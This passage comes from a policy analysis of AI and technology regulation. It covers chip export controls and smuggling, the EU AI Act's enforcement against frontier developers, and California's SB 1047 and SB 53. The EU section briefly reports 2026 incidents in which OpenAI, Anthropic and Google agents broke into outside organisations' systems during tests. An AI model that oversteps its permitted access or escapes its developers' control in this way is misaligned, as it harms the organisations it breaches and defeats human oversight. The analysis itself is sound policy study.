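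The two explanations are hard to separate, because a technology usually gets cheaper as companies build more of it. Suppose each doubling of total capacity cuts the cost by 20%. After three doublings the cost is 0.8³, or 51% of the original, and after six it is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A regulator who stopped construction after the third doubling would leave the technology at about twice the cost it could have reached, and people would later say that it had never been competitive. But nobody knows whether reactor costs would have fallen this way. France built reactors far more steadily, and its costs still crept up. Regulation probably caused much of the tenfold increase in the United States, but blaming it for the whole increase goes too far.

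In 2011 the German government decided to close all the country's nuclear reactors, and the last three shut in 2023. High construction costs cannot explain the decision, because the owners had paid for the plants long before. The government also gave the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. Germany gave up a profitable technology because voters feared it, but France kept its reactors and China went on building new ones.

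### Which cases survive the selection problem

People often abandon unattractive technologies, which weakens all these lists as evidence of restraint. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined abandoned AI systems through an incident database and a survey of practitioners, and found that ethical concerns were one cause among many. If a technology was both dangerous and useless, its absence is no evidence of whether governments can resist a useful one.

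The lists also leave out the failures. Suppose all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine. If people had tried and failed to stop another 40 technologies, restraint would have worked 80% of the time, but with 1,600 failures it would have worked only 9% of the time. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes one failure that resembles AI more than most of the successes do. England banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers, and by the 1840s Parliament had abandoned the bans. The paper adds that few past technologies offered economic gains as large as some people expect from AI.

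Maas sees a bias in the other direction. Weapons that were never built get far less attention than those that were, and historians tend to assume afterwards that the abandoned ones could never have worked. In *No True Scotland* he argues for admitting evidence from a wide range of societies, including premodern ones. That is sensible for learning what is possible, but it does not help much in estimating how often restraint succeeds against a strong incentive. A few well-documented cases are more useful for that than a long list.

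Recombinant DNA, German nuclear power and heritable editing meet that standard best. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research had the skill and strong professional reasons to continue, although they stopped only briefly. Germany closed profitable reactors. Heritable editing has investors funding it and families who want it, and doctors have had the basic tools since at least 2018, although many couples can avoid passing on a hereditary disease by screening embryos instead. Geoengineering and vaccine trials meet the standard in part, because the benefits were large but hard for any one actor to collect. Human cloning mostly doesn't meet it, since cloning works badly in animals and few people want to clone humans. Mirror life doesn't count yet because nobody can create it.

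Maas finds that several conditions that helped restrain past technologies are absent or weaker in AI, including long development with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI Impacts adds that the danger from nuclear plants grows roughly with their number, whereas one powerful AI system might threaten everyone. It concludes that a rule that worked as well as nuclear regulation would still not be good enough for AI.

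*Muddling Along* replies that governments cannot yet tell the promises made for AI from ordinary hype, so they may feel less temptation than economists assume. This argument becomes less convincing as AI companies' sales grow. Its better argument is that centres of innovation are hard to move. It infers that American rules slowed nuclear research everywhere, because countries still build basic reactor types that date from before 1970, although engineers have updated the designs considerably since then. But China already has its own centre of AI innovation, which ChinaTalk estimates is only months behind. An American government that halted AI would therefore have to consider whether China would do the same, a concern Germany did not have about France when it closed its reactors.

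## US chip export controls: enforcement and smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back Chinese AI through export controls, without China's consent. The controls forbid companies to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. No other limit on AI has faced so strong an opponent for so long, so these controls are the best test so far of whether a government can control compute.

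### Why chips are the easiest input to control

Building frontier AI takes researchers, data, algorithms and chips. Researchers can move abroad, and anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost. But AI chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a leading developer needs a great many of them.

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of those on sale, and AMD is its main American rival. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures for both. To print its finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. American law reaches these foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule. The rule can cover a product made abroad with American technology or equipment even if it has no American parts, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains.

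The first controls covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with each other quickly. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 officials dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers couldn't get around the controls by combining many small chips. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), they also extended the controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

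Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration began to require a licence for it in April 2025 and relented in July. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). China then restricted imports of the H20.

### How many chips reached China

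An early forecast of chip smuggling was probably too low. CNAS (2023) expected smugglers to move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, though it considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible.

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which calculates the total twice, once from the export side and once from inside China. It counts newer and older chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

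On the export side, the researchers listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of these come from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that denies wrongdoing. The researchers discounted the total for false claims and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. If half of the 300,000 reached China and one smuggled chip in four is detected, the true total is 600,000. It would be under 190,000 if 80% are detected, and 1.5 million if only 10% are. The one-in-four figure is partly borrowed from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is little more than an informed guess.

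For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, using reports by journalists who had spoken to some of the dealers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 falls within that range, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS.

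These numbers also allow a rough estimate of each country's compute. Epoch AI says that 300,000 is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so that total is about 1.2 million. It says that 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock, so the world's stock is about 22 million. It gives no total for the United States, so the last row of the table assumes that American companies own between half and three-quarters of the world's stock.

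| Smuggled through 2025 | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of China's compute | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| Compared with US compute | 2–3% | 4–6% | 10–15% |

So smuggling matters a lot to China but has very little effect on the overall balance. The table leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The enforcement agency

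The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces these rules and the controls on all other sensitive exports. Congress gave it $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). About $122 million of that pays for enforcement, equal to 5% of the value of the chips in the Supermicro case. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

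BIS has only 25 export control officers abroad. In fiscal year 2025 it made 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* says officers posted abroad made about 88% of them. That is roughly 65 checks per officer, for all kinds of goods. For 2027 BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including about 290 new agents and at least 40 more officers abroad. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, so Congress seems willing to pay for most of this.

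Penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but they are still small compared with smugglers' profits. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025 would have cost about $8.5 billion. Smugglers often resell at a markup of 50% or more, which would bring them over $4 billion. If the authorities catch one in four smugglers, the formula for when obeying pays implies that penalties on those caught would have to exceed $3.2 billion. The 2025 penalties were about a tenth of that, and they covered every type of export. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since fines arrive years after the offence and smugglers also risk prison, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A bigger enforcement budget and stiffer penalties could reduce the problem.

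### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations, but the government had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

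A Malaysian subsidiary may have kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the no-sell decision, according to a New York Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission. Commerce restricted sales to Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, about two years after it began to investigate, by adding the company to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations.

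By then the case had become a scandal. In October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. The Chinese government dismisses the claim. Jensen Huang admitted an affair and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump had lobbied the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

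Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers get Nvidia's chips into China, at some point in the supply chain beyond "our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he denied any knowing violation and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. A few weeks earlier, he had said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Whatever investigators prove, the government relied heavily on the records of Nvidia, which profits from each sale.

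### Checking where a chip is

Software can already estimate roughly where a chip is. Nvidia's system, Fleet Intelligence, runs on the customer's servers and reports on their chips. It can estimate a chip's position by measuring how long the chip takes to reply to a message. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds or less there and back, the chip is at most about 1,000 km of cable away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay.

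Until recently the system was almost entirely voluntary, and a smuggler would decline to install it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would make the system compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. The system covers more than 100,000 chips so far, probably no more than about 1% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and no start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software also cannot switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country.

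An industry group that includes Nvidia told lawmakers that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. Nvidia later changed its mind, which is a reason to give such warnings less weight. Industry forecasts of the cost of environmental regulation also proved unreliable. But tracking would not stop a chip's owner from renting it to someone in China.

### The chips that Washington approved

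In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a far better chip than the H20, for a 25% fee. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for looser rules, arguing that the controls had not slowed China and that Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips. PC Gamer's *The US just allowed China to get Nvidia H200 chips* notes that the Justice Department had just announced a $160 million case against people accused of smuggling chips, including the H200.

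Between December and May, the Commerce Department approved the sale to China of 879,868 chips, most of them H200s or AMD's equivalent, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, so if every approved chip had arrived, China's compute would have grown by almost half, which is more than smugglers had probably added in two years.

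None of the chips had reached China by May. Kessler said in July that very few had, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. It says the licences came with strict conditions, and China reportedly planned to limit imports. The American government had chosen to relax its rule, and Chinese policy may have done as much as American law to keep the chips out.

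### Closing the rental gap

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent time on them in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule forbade exports "for an entity" based in China but left unclear whether that included renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

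Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The rule therefore allows useful work without a licence, but not the training of a leading model.

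Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, mainly for American companies.

The rule may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law to change this. BIS also, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

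### The defence bill

Congress may supply the missing authority. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, and would restrict rental abroad.
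- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or a similar safeguard on advanced chips that leave the country.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. ASML could still service some machines in China, but only with American permission.

Congress had not yet passed the package in early December, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded lawmakers to drop a milder measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying chips. The Overwatch bill had wide support before the scandal. In January a House committee approved it 42 to 2 despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). The bill's progress suggests that a determined company can delay a popular rule for about a year but can lose its influence quickly.

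### Did the controls slow China?

One reading is that export controls cannot restrain powerful actors. After three years of increasingly strict rules, smugglers supplied perhaps a third of China's compute. The chips' seller had influence with the president, who relaxed the rules. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only six or seven months.

The other reading is that the controls worked despite the smuggling, and that their drawbacks were tolerable. On the figures above, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the United States had six to nine times as many. Without smuggling, the ratio would have been nine to fourteen. Before the 2023 rule, China and a few other restricted countries accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If China had kept a fifth of the world's stock, it would have had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents,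 more than double the actual number. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* that Huawei, China's main chip designer, made its recent gains with a chip it obtained illegally from foreign suppliers, and that its next chip will be worse because Huawei has to rely on Chinese factories.

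Chip sellers have borne most of the cost of the export controls. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the 2025 restriction, which gives an idea of the sales at stake. A loss on that scale is serious for Nvidia but small for the American economy.

The second reading is more convincing about compute, although some of the gap may come from China's own import limits and its companies' smaller budgets. The first is more convincing about models. If compute decided everything, China, with perhaps a seventh of US compute, ought to be more than seven months behind. Besides copying American methods, Chinese developers could rent chips abroad. Controls on chips alone seem to delay Chinese models by only months.

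The controls were never meant to make AI safe. When officials tightened them in 2023, their main concern was to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said of the Chip Security Act, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Nothing in the rules requires American developers to use their lead to take precautions, though supporters can argue that it gives them time to do so. Export controls would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which came from an American company.

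If China joined an agreement, its police would have a reason to look for smuggled chips, which they lack under the US controls because selling those chips is legal inside China. But when a treaty's chip registry began, there would already be hundreds of thousands of chips that no outsider could locate. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, run for three months at 40% of full speed, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the EU's threshold.

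## The EU AI Act: compliance costs and early enforcement

Unlike the American chip controls, the EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that build frontier AI, and since August 2026 the EU has had the power to fine them. The Act therefore offers early evidence on how much binding rules cost and whether a regulator can enforce them.

Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI. It bans a few and sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The political argument has mostly been about the cost of the high-risk rules, though the rules on general-purpose models matter more for stopping unsafe AI.

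### What developers of the largest models must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The developer can dispute that presumption, and the Commission can apply the label to models below the threshold. Renting 750 H100 chips for a year, enough for 10^25 FLOP, would cost about €13 million at an assumed €2 an hour for each chip, so a well-funded start-up can cross the threshold.

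The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as chemical or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

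A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it set out in advance which risks they would consider unacceptable, and they let outside experts test their most capable models. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the five days start only when the company learns that its model was involved, so no deadline would have been running during the week OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

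The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

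### From requests to investigations

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

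The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model for not complying, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information".

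*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a press report that the AI Office found the documents the companies first volunteered insufficient. On 6 November it sent them more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said her officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

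KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reported that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. By then the Commission had fined nobody under these rules. It has moved faster than the US Commerce Department, which took about two years to restrict sales to Megaspeed. But half a year between a breach and a formal investigation is a long time when developers release new models every few months.

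The AI Office is also small. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the total at about 125. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says this is nowhere near enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter objecting that the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.

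American pressure may be a bigger obstacle than staffing. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. An anonymous EU official told The New Indian Express that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. This supports the objection that powerful actors escape binding rules, although the expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the pressure has not stopped enforcement altogether.

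### Does the Act cover laboratory tests?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. All the summer's breaches happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament warn that the current rules omit the testing phase, leaving Europeans "unprotected".

The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The text gives him some support, because developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

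OpenAI could plausibly argue that the duties apply only to models that reach the market, and that it never meant to sell the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If the EU's courts agreed, the Act would not cover the stage at which developers lost control of their agents in 2026. Google has the same interest in such a ruling. It admitted in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

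The Act has other, undisputed limits. It excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It sets no ceiling on capability, so a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP faces more duties but not a ban. A developer may build superintelligence if it assesses the risks and reduces them to a level it can defend to the AI Office. If the Office were not satisfied, it could remove the model from the European market, but the company could keep developing and using it in California.

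### Where the €31 billion came from

The best-known estimate of the Act's cost comes from a study that the Commission published with its draft in April 2021. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies wrote the study, which assumed that a typical AI system costs €170,000. It estimated that the extra work the draft required for a high-risk system, such as testing, documentation and human oversight, would add about €29,000, or 17%.

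The study's 17% estimate applied only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies that did none of the required work already. News coverage soon dropped these qualifications. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* described the figure as a share of "total AI investment costs", which suggests it covered all AI. If one system in ten were high-risk and all systems cost the same, compliance would add at most 1.7% to the total.

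The Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that favours industry, then published a much larger estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, a figure it attributed to the EU's own impact assessment. CEPS (2021) objected that the numbers came from its own study and that the Center had changed them. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system, a company's written procedures for checking its work, would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

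The highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, which is probably where the €400,000 came from. A firm would pay that much only in its first year, and only if it had no such system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission officials had left the cost out because most companies that make AI already had one, and said including it would be "misleading". Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, replied that the total depends on what fraction of AI systems count as high-risk. He was right, and leaving the cost out understated the burden on a new firm. But his total looks too high if most firms already had the procedures.

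The €31 billion figure was still repeated after these objections. Tech Monitor said it came from the Commission's own assessment, and The Parliament Magazine later used it in the headline *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Spread over five years and 450 million people, it comes to about €14 per person per year.

### Small firms and frontier developers

Later estimates come mostly from businesses and people who want looser rules or later deadlines. They include one in *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, and one from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, reported in Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*.

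| Source | Estimated cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | A firm with no quality management system |
| *Making digital regulation work* | From about €200,000 a year | A small or medium-sized firm |
| The Parliament Magazine | €320,000–600,000, then up to €150,000 a year | An industrial firm with 50 workers |
| DIGITALEUROPE | €3.3 billion a year | All companies together |

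If the firm pays each of its 50 workers €60,000 a year, compliance would cost 11–20% of its €3 million annual payroll at first and up to 5% a year afterwards. That is a heavy burden, even if these forecasts are as inflated as many industry forecasts about pollution rules were. Nobody can check them yet because the high-risk rules have not taken effect.

The large frontier developers do not seem to have published what they spend on complying with the Act, so this estimate uses assumed figures. A company that employs 100 people on compliance at €300,000 each and spends another €20 million on outside testing would spend €50 million a year. If it trains one leading model a year for €500 million, in line with Carl Robichaud's estimate, compliance adds 10% to the cost of training. If its annual sales are €30 billion, compliance takes less than 0.2% of revenue. The extra cost would be lower than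 this, because these companies already do much of the testing voluntarily.

The fine looks large compared with that cost. For a company with sales of €30 billion, a 3% fine is €900 million. By the formula p > G / (G + L), a company that would save €50 million by ignoring the rules is better off obeying if the chance of a fine exceeds 50/950, or about 5%. If obeying meant shelving a model worth €2 billion in profit, the chance would have to exceed 2,000/2,900, or about 69%. So the fine is probably large enough to make companies write reports and pay for tests, but too small to make them give up a very profitable model. The Commission would have to threaten their access to the European market to achieve that.

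### The Omnibus and its delays

The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. Most now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Cost was one of the main arguments for the delay. An article in The Parliament Magazine warned that expensive rules would hold back investment in a region that attracts only 7.5% of the world's AI spending. *Making digital regulation work* gives a better reason. Companies were waiting for about 35 technical standards on how to comply, and most would be ready only months before the deadline, even though putting a single standard into practice can take 6–12 months. Firms that started work before the standards were ready might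 have paid for the wrong changes.

However, the delay means that people turned down for a job or a loan by a faulty system must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Companies that prepared on time gained nothing from the delay, and next time they may wait to see whether the deadline moves. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief, argued for clearer rules and fewer overlaps without weakening the protection of fundamental rights. A short delay to finish the standards was reasonable, though lawmakers could have given more time only to small firms, which had the strongest case for it.

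The Omnibus is only limited evidence for the political objection. The EU delayed a law it had passed two years earlier, and it also shelved a plan to make AI companies easier to sue. But it kept the deadline for enforcing the systemic-risk duties, and it added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

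### Late and missing products

Europeans have sometimes had to wait for AI products. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its release in the United States and Britain, because the Irish privacy regulator had questions about it. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, roughly five months after their American release, and blamed the EU's digital competition law. In 2024 Meta withheld a Llama model that could process images in the EU, after a dispute with regulators over training on Europeans' posts.

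These delays do consumers some harm, but they are poor evidence against the AI Act. They all began before its duties on general-purpose models took effect, and the disputes behind them mostly concerned privacy and competition law. If a developer now had to finish safety tests before releasing a model in Europe, it might also release it later there than elsewhere, but such a delay would be part of the Act's purpose.

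In 2026, US export control orders also kept Anthropic's Mythos from Europe. The AI Office had to wait months to test it, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again.

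## AI legislation in the United States: lobbying, elections and public opinion

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Congress has debated one since 2023 but has passed nothing that binds frontier AI developers, and states have regulated some of what Congress has not. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

### California's vetoed bill

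In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure that it could be shut down. The bill barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It also required outside auditors to check developers' compliance every year.

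The early drafts put a heavy burden of proof on developers by requiring "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. They would also have created a state agency and made false safety statements a crime. In August 2024 Wiener dropped the agency and the criminal penalty, and reduced the developers' duty to "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

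Companies such as Meta that publish their models for anyone to download feared liability for what strangers did with the copies, and academics feared that companies would stop sharing models with them. The amendments partly met the companies' objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Other opponents said that AI companies would leave California, or that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill.

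California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He appointed a working group to study the subject instead, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

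Newsom was right that a compute threshold misses small models, but that is a better reason to add a second rule than to have none. The warning that AI companies would leave California looks weak so far. Those in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). By then California had a frontier AI law, though it required much less of companies than the bill Newsom vetoed.

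### What it took to get a signature

Newsom signed that law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Wiener wrote it too, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
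| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No rule |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Time limit for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

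Wiener got the law passed by giving up the provisions that could have stopped a model. The law now mostly requires disclosure, so a developer must publish its safety plan but can write a weak one.

The smaller fine also changes a company's incentives. Suppose a developer would avoid $9 million in lost sales and legal costs (G) by hiding an incident. By the formula p > G / (G + L), a fine (L) of $1 million makes reporting the better choice only if the chance of exposure (p) is above 90%. For a model whose training compute cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $50 million, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. But that larger fine would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

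SB 53 makes exposure somewhat more likely by requiring large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and forbidding retaliation against those who use it. According to National Law Review, whistleblowers who win in court can recover their lawyers' fees. Insiders can be more useful than inspectors, as when a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

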